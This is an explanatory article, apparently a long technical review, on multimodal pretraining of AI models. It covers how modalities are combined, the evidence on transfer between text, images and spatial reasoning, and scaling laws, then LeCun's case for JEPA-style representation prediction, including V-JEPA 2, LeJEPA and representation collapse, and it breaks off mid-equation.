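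Splitting the capacity in half is still a guess about how much each modality needs. In a mixture of experts, the split is learned during training. Each feed-forward network is replaced with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. In one of Tong and colleagues' models, the router picks 16 of 256 experts, so each token uses 1.5 billion of the model's 13.5 billion parameters. The router might send an image patch of broken china and the word "breaks" to some of the same experts.

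Nobody specified which of that model's experts should handle pictures. After training on a trillion tokens, most handled mainly text, although a term in the loss encouraged the router to use them all equally. Experts for pictures, or for both, were more common in the later layers. The model also used nearly the same experts for describing pictures as for drawing them. This suggests that the two tasks share much of their processing, though the same expert could do different things in each. The uneven workload also leaves some hardware idle while other hardware is busy.

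### Video and sound

Many systems treat video as a series of still images. Flamingo and the model by Tong and colleagues both take one frame per second and encode each frame separately. For a clip filmed at 30 frames per second, this discards 29 of every 30 frames.

A cup that falls from a table 90 centimetres high reaches the floor in about 0.43 seconds. If a model receives one frame of video per second, there is a 43% chance that a frame shows the cup in the air, and at most one frame can. The frames may show a cup on the table and then pieces on the floor, but the model cannot measure from them how the cup sped up as it fell. The full clip, at 30 frames per second, would contain about 13 frames of the fall.

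Developers accept this loss because each frame uses many tokens. At 256 tokens per frame, a minute of video takes about 15,000 tokens at one frame per second and about 460,000 at thirty. Flamingo compresses a clip of any length into 64 tokens, so longer clips get fewer tokens per second.

Other tokenizers encode several frames together, which lets them record movement. Emu3 turns four frames into 4,096 tokens, the same number it uses for one still picture. At that rate, its context of 131,072 tokens holds at most 128 frames, or about four seconds of video at full frame rate. The Emu3 team also removed clips with very little or very extreme motion before tokenization, so the training data lacked some kinds of movement. According to the video survey, Video-LaVIT saves tokens in another way, by encoding occasional key frames separately from the motion between them.

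Sound can reach a language model through a separately trained audio network, as pictures do in late fusion, or more directly. *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* (Lacombe and Martins, 2026) describes Google's model as "unified, encoder-free". According to Webmasto's *Google'dan dizüstü bilgisayarlar için yapay zeka devrimi*, a Turkish news report, the model maps the raw sound signal straight into the space that holds its text tokens. Images enter through one matrix multiplication, with information about position and some rescaling. The main network then has to learn the processing that a separate vision or audio network would otherwise have done.

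Every digital recording loses some of the original sound. One made at 16,000 samples per second, a common rate for speech, contains nothing above 8,000 hertz. Converting speech to text before processing it loses much more, including tone of voice, and a transcript of a cup crashing to the floor might be blank. Sound can also make up for missing video frames. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Gemma 4 12B squeezes multimodal AI onto a laptop* describes a demonstration in which the model analysed a clip of about five minutes as 313 frames, one per second, together with the audio. With the same kind of input, it could detect the crash of a cup even if no frame showed the cup falling.

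Robot actions can enter in a similar way, and Tong and colleagues simply write navigation commands as text.

### Which of today's models are native?

Google has said that Gemma 4 12B has no separate encoders, but that alone doesn't show that it learned all its modalities together from the start. A developer could also build a model without separate encoders by attaching new input layers to a finished language model and continuing to train it.

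Researchers classify other models inconsistently. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* lists Gemini, Llama 4 and Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as models that integrated vision from the beginning of training. Wu and colleagues still call late fusion the dominant approach, and cite a 2026 Kimi paper as an example of it. If they mean the same model, they may disagree partly because they define the terms differently. For example, Tong and colleagues trained their main network from scratch on text and pictures, which makes it native, but it usually gets its pictures through a frozen vision network, as in late fusion. Wu and colleagues' own model uses a single input layer for patches and no pretrained vision network.

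It is unconfirmed whether the strongest models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, were pretrained natively. The Gemini model on the list dates from 2025, so its inclusion doesn't show how Google's newer models were trained. Users can't tell from what a model does either, since LLaVA could discuss photographs in 2023 with a single matrix connecting its image encoder to its language model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni* advertises a model that can "create anything from anything", starting with video, but a language model connected to a separately trained video generator could also fit that description.

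## Does training on several modalities make a model more capable?

Training on several modalities makes a model more capable in some areas but not all. In experiments that trained models from scratch, training on text made them better at describing and drawing pictures, but training on pictures barely changed their general language ability. The clearest gain outside vision was a modest improvement on spatial problems described entirely in words, such as following a route.

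Comparing commercial models can't settle the question, because multimodal and text-only models usually also differ in size, training text and later training. When multimodal training starts from a finished language model, it is also hard to tell what the model learned from images and what it had already learned from text. Tong and colleagues trained their models from scratch for this reason, and several other teams did the same in 2025 and 2026.

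### What pictures do to language

Tong and colleagues trained one model on 520 billion tokens of text, and others on the same amount of text plus 520 billion tokens of visual data. They then compared the models' perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better). Adding video without captions gave slightly lower perplexity on web text than training on text alone. Adding captioned pictures from the web gave the highest perplexity of any mixture. Relative to the text-only model, every mixture did slightly worse on a separate collection of notes, which resembled the training text less, than on web text.

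They suspect that the captions, not the pictures, make the model slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. The model learns to predict many captions, and a caption such as "red ceramic mug, side view" is unlike most sentences on a web page. In their measurements, text prediction was also worse with the captions that differed most from the web text, but they compared only three sources of captions. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* similarly found that adding up to 200 billion tokens of captioning data to 50 billion tokens of text slightly lowered scores on language tests, and it also attributes the drop to the captions' wording.

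Testing this explanation requires changing the images while keeping the text the same. In *More Than Seeing*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this by training pairs of models at six sizes, from 71 million to 3 billion active parameters. Both models in a pair trained on 250 billion tokens of text and 75 billion tokens of documents that mix text and images, in the same order. For one of the two, they replaced every image patch with the same blank padding token. That model would still receive the sentence "a cup falls and breaks on the kitchen floor", but with an equal number of blank tokens in place of the photograph's patches.

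They measured the benefit of the pictures as a relative gap in loss:

gap = (L_pad − L_img) / L_img

The gap is the percentage by which the loss of the model with blanks, L_pad, exceeds that of the model with pictures, L_img. Losses of 2.16 and 2.00, for example, would give a gap of 8%. On ordinary text, the gap stayed between −0.095% and +0.128%, with a mean of −0.006%, so the pictures made practically no difference. On the words in the image-text documents, it rose from 3.35% to 8.09% as the computation spent on those documents grew about 24-fold. As expected, pictures helped the model predict captions, and the rise shows that the same kind of pictures helped more in larger training runs.

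| Study | What changed | Effect on predicting ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| Tong and colleagues | Added video without captions | Slightly better on web text |
| Tong and colleagues | Added captioned web pictures | Worst of the mixtures |
| *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* | Added captioning data | Slightly worse |
| *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* | Added photographs to generate, mostly without captions | Slightly worse |
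| Wu and colleagues, October 2026 | Replaced pictures with blanks, kept the words | Almost none |

The padding design reconciles most of these results. Both models in a pair read the same captions, so any harm from the captions' wording affects both, and the comparison measures only the effect of the pictures, which is close to zero. This fits Tong and colleagues' finding that adding video did no harm, and it explains why teams that added captions along with pictures saw performance drop.

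It doesn't explain the photographs in the fourth row. The models with padding were trained only to predict text, whereas *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* trained models to generate pictures, mostly without captions. Learning to generate photographs raised text perplexity by 0.075, about half a percent of the typical values in the paper. Generating complicated pictures probably takes up some capacity that the network would otherwise use for language.

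Learning to generate plain coloured rectangles, on the other hand, lowered text perplexity by 0.211. A coloured rectangle contains almost no visual knowledge, which suggests that small language gains are not a reliable sign of such knowledge. The gain also depended on the architecture. A network with separate feed-forward networks for each modality benefited, but one that used the same parameters for text and pictures did worse than a text-only model by 0.272, even with the rectangles.

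The same team behind the padding experiment had earlier estimated what multimodal training costs in computation. In *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, published in July 2026, Wu and colleagues added multimodal tokens equal to 10%, 20% or 30% of the text tokens. They then used fitted curves to estimate how much computation each mixture would need to match the text loss of a text-only model:

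total computation needed = (1 + r) × Γ × C₀

With 0.3 multimodal tokens for every text token, the mixed model needed 0.899 times as much computation on ordinary text as the text-only model. Including the multimodal tokens, its total computation was 1.3 × 0.899, or 1.169 times that of the text-only model. This was 16.9% more, compared with 4.7% and 9.8% more for the smaller ratios.

Since Γ was below 1, the models must have learned something from the multimodal data that was useful for ordinary text. The later padding experiment suggests that they learned this from the words in the image-text documents, because replacing the pictures with blanks did not change text loss.

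### What text and general data do for vision

Transfer from text to image generation is much stronger than the reverse. Tong and colleagues trained models on combinations of text and visual data, using 0 to 100 billion tokens of each. For any given amount of visual data, adding text improved the pictures the models generated. Part of this improvement is to be expected, because the tests use written prompts. But *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* found that text also helps models generate pictures without a prompt.

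That paper distinguishes understanding pictures (describing them or answering questions about them) from generating them. Training on understanding clearly improved generation, but training on generation did little for understanding or language. This suggests that developers can devote most of the training to text and understanding. In a test with 13.5-billion-parameter models trained on 2 trillion tokens, a mixture with 5% generation data scored higher than a mixture with 25% generation data on language (54.3% to 52.9%), visual questions (43.1% to 41.4%) and matching pictures to their prompts.

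The paper also tested transfer one concept at a time, using computer-rendered scenes of simple objects. In one test, the team removed everything yellow from the image-generation data but kept it in the captions and questions. The model learned about yellow from the questions, but it drew yellow objects no better than a model that had never been trained on the colour. Knowledge of shapes also did not transfer. Knowledge of size, number and spatial relations partly transferred from questions to drawing.

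In the reverse direction, models that had only drawn a colour or shape could not answer questions about it at first. But when given a little training on such questions, they learned faster than models that had never encountered that colour or shape. So a test straight after the original training can miss knowledge that a model could use after a little practice.

General data can also help more than extra data from the task itself. Tong and colleagues trained one model on 100 billion tokens of questions about pictures, and others on 20 billion tokens of questions plus 80 billion tokens of text, video or captioned pictures. All the mixed models answered more questions correctly than the first, even the one whose extra data was video without any text. The 100 billion tokens of questions probably contain a lot of repetition, which would make them less useful, but adding general data still makes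 sense for a developer with a limited supply of questions.

They found the same pattern when models had to predict what a camera on a moving robot would see next. A model received four frames and a movement command written as text, and predicted the next frame. It could then compare possible routes by predicting where each would lead. With 200 billion training tokens, results were competitive even when only 1% of the tokens came from navigation recordings, and using more recordings improved results very little. Uncaptioned video was the most useful supplement.

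This is good evidence for breadth, because most of the skill came from data unrelated to steering robots. It is weaker evidence for learning efficiency, because even one per cent of 200 billion tokens is 2 billion, or roughly 1.5 million navigation examples at 256 tokens per frame. The test also scored planned routes against recorded ones, and acting on such predictions in the real world brings further difficulties.

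### Spatial reasoning without pictures

The strong claim about modalities is that text alone is not enough, and supporting it takes more than this. If a model learns something general from pictures, it should also do better on problems that contain no pictures.

In their July paper, Wu and colleagues found that models trained with multimodal data did better than text-only models on questions about mazes and maps described in text, and the gap was wider for larger models. But the multimodal models were also trained on more words and for longer. The padding experiment removes both differences.

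Wu and colleagues tested their models from the padding design on 15 sets of text-only spatial problems. At the end of training, the largest model trained with pictures scored 44.3%, compared with 39.9% for the one trained with blanks. Its average lead during training was largest in planning (5.2 points), followed by navigation (3.0) and locating objects (2.9). For spatial relations, geometry and physical common sense, the average difference was at most 0.6 points in either direction.

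The final scores make the advantage look larger and steadier than it was. The team tested the largest pair of models 13 times during training. The model trained with pictures led by about 1.9 points on average across these tests, but was very slightly behind in three. Each model was trained only once, so some of the difference could be chance. Still, there is reason to take the difference seriously, because it appeared mainly in tasks where a model has to track a changing arrangement, and pictures show arrangements directly.

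In the planning problems, the model must build a tower of blocks in a given order, one legal move at a time. For towers of 5 to 12 blocks, the largest model with pictures succeeded in 16.6% of attempts and the one with blanks in 13.0%. When they failed, the model with blanks more often stopped before finishing the tower, while the model with pictures more often tried an impossible move, such as picking up a block with another on top of it. The pictures may have helped the model represent the finished tower, but not follow the rules for building it.

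The models also sometimes gave correct answers with faulty reasoning. The team read all 12 models' explanations for eight problems. Of the 27 correct answers, 13 had a consistent explanation and 9 had an explanation with a serious error. In one case, the largest model with pictures described a route with a wrong turn but still named the right destination.

*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) looks for an explanation in the internal states of multimodal models. It identifies a direction in those states that is linked to vision and removes it while the model answers questions in text. If the model then does worse on spatial problems but not on symbol manipulation, it was probably using visual structure to solve the spatial ones. The paper concludes that multimodal models rely on such structure even when they are given no image.

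### When should the pictures arrive?

Developers often train a language model first and add vision later. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* argues that this leads to "vision laziness", in which the parts of the network that process pictures contribute less and the model relies on what it learned from text.

To test this, the team started with language models trained on 0 to 800 billion tokens of text. They added new feed-forward networks for images, then trained each model further on the same 200 billion tokens, half of them visual. The more text a model had trained on beforehand, the weaker the activity in its image networks and the less it attended to image patches. When shown the photograph of the broken cup, such a model might rely on the fact that cups in kitchens are usually whole. These measurements matter only if the models also perform worse, because weak activity isn't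 a fault in itself.

The paper's main evidence on performance is less convincing than it looks. Each model trained on 1 trillion tokens in total, and visual ability fell steadily as the team introduced pictures later. But a model that trained on 800 billion tokens of text first saw only 100 billion visual tokens, compared with 500 billion for one that mixed text and pictures from the start, so some of the decline must come from seeing fewer pictures.

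A larger experiment controlled for this by packing the same number of visual tokens into the last 40% of training. The model trained on pictures early still did better, but by much less. It scored 41.4% on visual questions, compared with 40.7%, and its language accuracy was about one point higher. So timing matters, but in this experiment it mattered less than the data mixture.

Adding vision after language pretraining doesn't have to harm a model's language ability either. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) compared several ways of doing this, and the models' text scores stayed within a point of a text-only control's. A vision encoder trained from scratch alongside the language model did better than one already trained to match pictures with captions, mostly on charts, text in pictures and visual detail. The paper suggests that a new encoder can adapt to the language model from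 the start, while an existing one has to unlearn some of its earlier training.

### Scaling laws for several modalities

Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, trained 457 models to find out how multimodal training improves with scale. Their models had up to 4 billion active parameters and learned from text and images but produced only text. The loss followed the same kind of formula that Hoffmann and colleagues had fitted to language models. Along the best combinations of model size and data, it fell with computation C roughly as:

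L ∝ C^−0.049

Ten times as much computation would lower the average loss by about 11%, which is almost the same rate as for GPT-3, whose exponent was −0.048. The reduction varied with the data, from about 9% for plain text to 13% for captions.

They also compared models that feed image patches straight into the main network with models that pass them through a vision encoder first. They call the second design late fusion, although they trained the encoder and the main network together from scratch, unlike in Flamingo or LLaVA. The two designs reached about the same loss with the same computation, but the one with an encoder needed more parameters. This doesn't contradict the evidence for vision laziness, which concerns when a model starts learning from images, not which part of the network receives them.

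Tong and colleagues fitted separate laws for text and pictures, and found that vision needs relatively more data. In their standard models, with a computation budget C, the best number of text tokens grew as C^0.53 and the best number of visual tokens as C^0.63. The matching exponents for model size were 0.47 and 0.37. Dividing one by the other gives the amount of data needed for a model with N parameters:

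text tokens ∝ N^(0.53/0.47) = N^1.13

visual tokens ∝ N^(0.63/0.37) = N^1.70

The ratio of visual to text tokens should therefore grow as about N^0.57, where N is the number of parameters. Going from 1 billion to 1 trillion parameters would multiply the ratio by about 51. A developer would have to train too little on pictures or far too much on text. In a mixture of experts, the exponents for data were closer, at 0.59 and 0.64. The same increase in active parameters would multiply the ratio by about 10, which is still large but easier to manage.

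Other studies don't find this difference. Shukor and colleagues' exponents for data were almost identical for captions (0.479) and plain text (0.477). In *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, the multimodal exponent was between 0.31 and 0.38, compared with about 0.35 for text. Both teams measured only how well a model predicts words, whereas Tong and colleagues measured how well it predicts pictures, which probably explains the different results. The greater need for data therefore seems to come from learning to generate pictures, which contain a lot of detail that isn't in captions.

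### Spiegel's objection

Some critics think joining modalities is the wrong approach, however well it scales. In The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (2025), Benjamin Spiegel, a doctoral student at Brown University, argues that this approach will not lead to human-level general intelligence in the near term. He holds that general intelligence must include the ability to solve physical problems, such as repairing a car or untying a knot. He thinks these require a model of the physical world that no amount of work with symbols can replace.

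His case starts with language. A model can learn never to write "the fridge is in the apple" either by learning how big fridges and apples are or by learning very specific rules about which words go together. He suspects that language models mostly do the latter, because next-token prediction rewards whatever is easiest to learn. The evidence he has in mind is like the Othello networks that predicted legal moves correctly but often got the board wrong. He adds that a list of moves at least determines the Othello board, while a description never fully determines the physical situation it describes.

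He thinks adding modalities doesn't solve this, because developers divide the world into text, images and actions and then try to join them. Even when all modalities share one representation space, separate decoders produce the words and pictures, so a concept's meaning can differ between modalities. People, by contrast, use overlapping abilities to read, look, speak and move. He also objects that training on human data copies finished concepts without teaching a model to form new ones. Scale worked for text and images because large amounts of both already existed, but no comparable body of data exists on what it is like to act with a body.

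In the experiment with yellow objects, a model that learned about a colour from questions could not use that knowledge in drawing, even though the same network handled both tasks. This supports his point about concepts quite directly. The evidence on vision laziness also supports his complaint about modules that developers train separately and join later.

Other results count against Spiegel's argument, or at least the stronger version of it. Visual training helps with spatial problems in text, and text training helps with generating pictures without prompts, which should not happen if separate modalities were only glued together. A more unified network also does not automatically work better. Spiegel wants one perception system for text, images and video, but networks that shared all their parameters did worse than those with some separate parts. He also suggests letting specialised processing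 emerge by itself, which is roughly what happened in Tong and colleagues' mixture of experts, where nobody assigned the experts to text or pictures.

None of these experiments tests his central claim, because none of the models acted in the world and learned from what happened. Better scores on text descriptions of block towers don't show that a model could stack real blocks. The models that learned from pictures also still tried to pick up blocks from underneath others. Results with robots are more relevant to that claim.

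The experiments don't test his objection about forming new concepts either, because they measured how well models learn and use concepts that people already have. His conclusion also depends on defining general intelligence to include physical skill. Someone who doesn't think physical skill is required could agree with much of his argument and still expect multimodal training to help.

### From small models to frontier systems

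The models in these experiments are small. Those with 13.5 billion parameters use 1.5 billion of them for each token and were trained on 2 trillion tokens. At the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, training one took about 1.8 × 10²² operations, roughly a thirtieth of what DeepMind used to train Chinchilla in 2022. Today's frontier models are larger than Chinchilla, and reinforcement learning changes them a great deal after pretraining. These experiments stopped at pretraining or added only a short round of training on visual questions.

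Results that stayed the same across model sizes are the safest to extrapolate to larger models. In the padding experiment, the effect of pictures on ordinary text was close to zero at all six sizes, over a 42-fold range, with no sign of becoming large. The advantage on spatial problems is much less predictable. From the smallest model to the largest, it was 0.3, 3.6, 0.0, 1.2, 1.2 and 4.4 points. The series as a whole doesn't support a forecast of rapid growth, despite the rise between the last two sizes.

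The benefit of pictures for predicting their captions grew roughly as computation to the power of 0.256. If this trend continued to 10²⁴ operations, the benefit would be about 64%, ten times its value at 10²⁰. It has to level off at some point, because a picture never fully determines its caption.

*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* suggests that very large models might behave qualitatively differently from small ones. With enough capacity, text and pictures might stop competing for it, and a model might learn to use picture generation to simulate what will happen, which could help its reasoning. The small models showed almost no transfer from generation to understanding, so this is still speculation. Developers could test it by repeating the padding experiment on a frontier model, but they would have to train the model twice.

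## Should a model predict raw data or abstract representations?

Predicting raw data has worked for text. Models that predict or match abstract representations are very good at recognising what is in pictures and video, but they can't produce a picture or a sentence on their own. Nobody has yet shown that either approach leads to human-level AI. Yann LeCun agrees with the builders of language models that machines should learn mainly by self-supervised prediction, but he thinks that predicting words and pixels won't be enough to reach that level.

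### LeCun's position

In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with a Google executive, LeCun says he had worked on predicting video for at least ten years before language models took off. He hoped that a system able to predict what happens next would learn that the world is three-dimensional and that objects move independently, but video turned out to be much harder than text. He had not expected self-supervision to succeed first with text, and was surprised that such a simple form of prediction worked so well there.

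He has no doubt that machines will eventually match people in every domain, but thinks this will take a few conceptual breakthroughs, not just larger models. He dislikes the phrase "general intelligence" because he considers human intelligence specialised too; a $30 gadget, for example, can beat most people at chess.

The progress of language models has not changed LeCun's mind. He told Wired that they were becoming really good at writing code, but that this is "not going to lead to human-level intelligence at all", as quoted in The News International's *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*. His two main technical arguments for this are that predicting pixels wastes a network's capacity on details nobody could predict, and that errors build up when a model writes one token after another.

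### Why not predict pixels?

A network can score every possible word, but LeCun and Misra note that it cannot score every possible picture. The number of possible colour frames of 224 by 224 pixels has more than 360,000 digits, and LeCun concludes that nobody knows how to represent a useful probability distribution over such frames.

The number of possible outputs can't be the whole objection, because text has the same problem. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of possible 1,000-token passages has about 5,000 digits, and language models handle this by predicting one token at a time. Emu3 does the same with pieces of images, and models that remove noise can produce plausible frames without calculating the probability of each possible frame. LeCun answers that turning video into tokens "doesn't work that well" because of the unpredictable detail.

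Suppose a video shows a cup falling in front of a window with a tree outside. The cup covers 500 pixels of the frame and the leaves cover 10,000. A loss that counts every pixel equally gives the leaves twenty times the weight of the cup, even though no network could learn to predict how each leaf will move. Predicting a single frame also causes blur. If a piece of the cup is equally likely to land a metre to the left or a metre to the right, the guess with the lowest squared error is the midpoint, where the piece never lands.

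A network that predicts representations can omit details such as leaves. LeCun compares this to the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates a gas's pressure to its volume, temperature and amount without using the positions of its molecules. He thinks finding what to ignore is at the root of both science and intelligence.

Predicting representations instead of pixels removes some of the uncertainty, but a model still needs a way to deal with the rest, because some unpredictable details matter. For example, nobody can predict exactly where the pieces of a broken cup will land, but someone walking barefoot could step on them. *VJEPA* (2026) points out that Meta's V-JEPA video models predict a single outcome in representation space, and proposes predicting a probability distribution over representations instead.

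### Do errors compound?

LeCun's other argument is a formula. PPC Land, a marketing news site, quotes it from the slides of a seminar he gave at New York University:

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

Here n is the number of tokens in the answer, and e is the chance that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. If e is 0.1%, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 37% chance of being correct, and one of 10,000 tokens has about a 1 in 22,000 chance. A different but equally good word doesn't count as an error, so e is far lower than the chance of failing to guess the exact next token.

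The algebra is right, but it relies on the assumptions that errors are independent and that a model can never recover from an error. The slide states only the first, which LeCun called a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, according to *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025). *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) treats both assumptions as empirical questions about real systems, especially those that use a program to check their output.

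Whether errors are independent makes a large difference even if a model never corrects itself. Suppose it makes no errors on nine questions out of ten, but has a 1% error rate per token on the tenth because it has misunderstood the subject. Its average error rate is 0.1% per token. If errors were independent, that rate would leave about 37% of its 1,000-token answers correct. Instead, about 90% are correct, because the errors are concentrated in a tenth of the answers.

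Recovery matters even more for long answers. The table compares two models that both go wrong at a rate of 0.1% per token. One can't recover, while the other has a 1% chance of recovering at each token after an error, so recovery takes about 100 tokens on average.

| Length of answer in tokens | Chance of ending on track, no recovery | Chance of ending on track, with recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 94% |
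| 1,000 | 37% | 91% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 91% |

If a model can recover from errors, the chance that its output is correct levels off instead of falling towards zero. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites evidence that language models' error rates fall at some points in a sequence, which is hard to explain if errors only accumulate.

Dependence between errors can also raise the failure rate, because a model may build on something false it has already written. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) describes this with a simple formula that multiplies the failure rate by 1 + c at each step, where c measures the effect of earlier errors. If the rate starts at 0.1% and c is 0.001, it reaches about 0.27% after 1,000 steps. The paper offers this as an intuition and does not fit c to data. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) also derives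 a decline in quality with length, but it assumes that later tokens never undo an earlier error, which is the point in dispute.

The Riemann hypothesis proof shows how badly the plain formula describes current systems. The shortened version has 76,000 lines, or 760,000 tokens at a guess of ten per line. A model that couldn't correct itself would need an error rate below about one in 1.1 million tokens to have even a 50% chance of writing it without a fatal error. Claude much more likely made mistakes and fixed them, since the Lean checker rejects any step that doesn't follow.

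LeCun's reply to examples like this, in his conversation with Manyika, is that systems which generate many candidate answers and pick the best are "no longer pure LLMs", because they use a primitive form of search. This distinction is reasonable, but it limits the formula to models that write straight through with no checking, and the leading systems of 2026 don't work like that. That leaves his claim that search should take place among abstract representations and not in text. The formula doesn't support that claim, because a model that predicts one representation after another can accumulate errors too.

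### How V-JEPA 2 learns from video

LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which he proposed in 2022. *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video* (2024) introduced the first V-JEPA and found that predicting representations was enough, with no other training objective, to learn useful features from video. Its successor is much larger. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained it at Meta as follows:

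1. The training program cuts a clip into patches, each two frames long and 16 by 16 pixels across. A clip of 16 frames at 256 by 256 pixels gives 2,048 patches.
2. It removes some of the patches, and a network called the encoder turns each remaining patch into a representation.
3. A smaller job falls to the predictor, another network. It receives these representations, along with markers for the positions of the missing patches, and guesses the representation of each missing patch.
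4. A slowly changing copy of the encoder, called the target encoder, processes the complete clip and supplies the right answers.
5. Training adjusts the encoder and the predictor to bring the guesses closer to those answers.

The loss is:

L = ‖ P_φ(Δ_y, E_θ(x)) − sg(E_θ̄(y)) ‖₁

Here x is the clip with patches missing, y is the complete clip, E_θ is the encoder, P_φ is the predictor and Δ_y is the position markers. The double bars with the subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute differences, counted only over the missing patches. Real representations are much longer than three numbers, but if the target for a patch were (0.2, 0.7, −0.4) and the prediction were (0.1, 0.9, −0.4), the loss for that patch would be 0.1 + 0.2 + 0 = 0.3.

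E_θ̄ is the target encoder. Its adjustable numbers are a running average of the encoder's:

θ̄ ← m θ̄ + (1 − m) θ

If m is 0.999, for example, each step moves the target encoder 0.1% of the way towards the current encoder. The "stop-gradient" operation, sg, treats the target as fixed, so training can improve the guess but can't change the target to match it.

Suppose the missing patches show the cup hitting the floor. The predictor only has to produce whatever the target encoder records about that part of the clip, which might include the fact that the cup broke but not the shape of each piece.

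Assran and colleagues trained models of up to a billion parameters on more than a million hours of video, then used probes to evaluate the frozen encoder on six tests covering objects and movements. Expanding the training set from 2 million to 22 million videos raised the average score by 1.0 point, a larger network added 1.5, and longer training added 0.8. With longer and higher-resolution clips as well, the average reached 88.2%, 4.0 points above the starting model. These steady gains are encouraging, but accuracy on six tests is weaker evidence about further scaling than a fitted loss curve would be.

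Nobody labelled the videos for pretraining, but human judgement influenced which ones were used. The team selected YouTube scenes that resembled the videos in several standard collections, including three that the tests also draw on. In a comparison on YouTube data alone, this selection added 1.4 points, more than the elevenfold increase in the number of videos did.

### Why representations collapse

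The target encoder is a copy of the network being trained, so the network helps determine its own targets. This makes collapse possible. If the encoder gives every patch the representation (0, 0, 0), so does the target encoder, and the predictor only has to output (0, 0, 0) to get a loss of zero. That is the lowest possible loss, even though the model is useless.

A network that must reconstruct pixels can't collapse in this way, because it needs information about the picture to rebuild it. In V-JEPA 2, the stop-gradient and the slow target encoder steer training away from collapse in practice, but the collapsed solution still has the lowest loss. A network might also collapse partially, using only a few of the numbers in its representation and recording a scene's brightness but little else.

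In *LeJEPA*, Balestriero and LeCun (2025) compare the usual safeguards to a game of Whac-A-Mole and replace them with a single extra loss term, SIGReg. This term pushes the representations towards an isotropic Gaussian distribution, so that measured in any direction they should form a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

Checking the shape of a distribution directly is hard when each representation has hundreds of numbers. SIGReg instead picks random directions, usually about a thousand, and measures how far each representation in the batch lies along each one. This gives one list of numbers per direction, which it compares with a bell curve using a statistical test from 1983:

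T = N ∫ |φ̂(t) − e^(−t²/2)|² w(t) dt

N is the number of representations in the batch, and w(t) is the weight given to each value of t. For each number z in the list, e^(itz) is a point on a circle of radius 1, at angle t times z, and φ̂(t) is the average of these points. If the numbers are well spread out, the points lie all round the circle and their average is near the centre. For a standard bell curve, the average at t = 2 is e^(−2), or about 0.135.

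In a collapsed network, every z in the list is the same, so all the points coincide and their average stays on the circle, at a distance of 1 from the centre. At t = 2, that average is at least 0.865 from the target, whatever the value of z. A partly collapsed network also gets a penalty, because its representations have too little spread in some directions. The program picks new directions at every step, so training can't leave a fault in a direction that SIGReg never checks.

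The full loss adds the two parts together:

L = (1 − λ) × prediction error + λ × SIGReg

Balestriero and LeCun recommend a λ of 0.05. The prediction part is simpler than in V-JEPA 2 because it has no predictor or target encoder. It pulls the representations of several views of one picture towards the average representation of the larger views.

Balestriero and LeCun chose a Gaussian because developers usually don't know in advance what people will use a representation for. If the representations vary a lot in one direction and hardly at all in another, a probe will do badly on tasks that depend on the second. They prove that, under certain conditions, an isotropic Gaussian gives the lowest error when any task might come up.

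In their experiments, the method worked on more than 60 network designs with little adjustment. A linear probe on the largest standard model reached 79% on ImageNet, a little above the 76.5% that Chen and colleagues got from a contrastive network in 2020. The training loss also had a correlation of about 85% with accuracy, whereas the loss of earlier JEPAs was a poor guide to their quality. This may be the more useful result, because developers could use the loss to choose between models without labels.

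The claim that LeJEPA eliminates collapse was too strong, though. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) report that 3 of 36 text-encoder training runs with the default SIGReg weight collapsed when they didn't limit the size of each adjustment. Limiting the adjustments prevented most of the collapses.

Das and Chaudhari (2026) show in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* that SIGReg doesn't reach its Gaussian target in practice. They argue that it shouldn't, because the target conflicts with the prediction part of the loss. In an isotropic Gaussian, a representation's length is independent of its direction, but pulling views together links the two. Their replacement controls length and direction separately and matched LeJEPA's accuracy on ImageNet with 4.7 times fewer passes through the data, so preventing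 collapse evidently doesn't require a perfect Gaussian.

### When does prediction recover the world's variables?

Vafa and colleagues used planetary orbits to show that a network can predict very well without learning the mechanism behind the data. By contrast, *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, May 2026) proves that in one idealised world, LeJEPA's best possible representation recovers the variables that generated the data.

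Imagine a scene that depends on a few hidden variables, such as a cup's position and tilt, collected in a list z. The network never sees z, only a picture that depends on it in some complicated way. A moment later, the variables have changed to:

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η

The variables in z and the noise terms in η are all independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1. ρ, which is between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old value remains. The square root keeps the variance at 1, so the world has the same distribution at both moments.

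LeJEPA learns features of the picture that change as little as possible between the two moments. Because SIGReg fixes each feature's variance at 1, the average squared change in a feature is 2 − 2r, where r is the correlation between its two values. Reducing the change therefore means raising the correlation.

A feature that simply equals one of the variables has a correlation of ρ. A curved feature does worse. Take z² − 1, where subtracting 1 makes the mean zero. Squaring the equation above gives:

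z′² = ρ²z² + 2ρ√(1 − ρ²) zη + (1 − ρ²)η²

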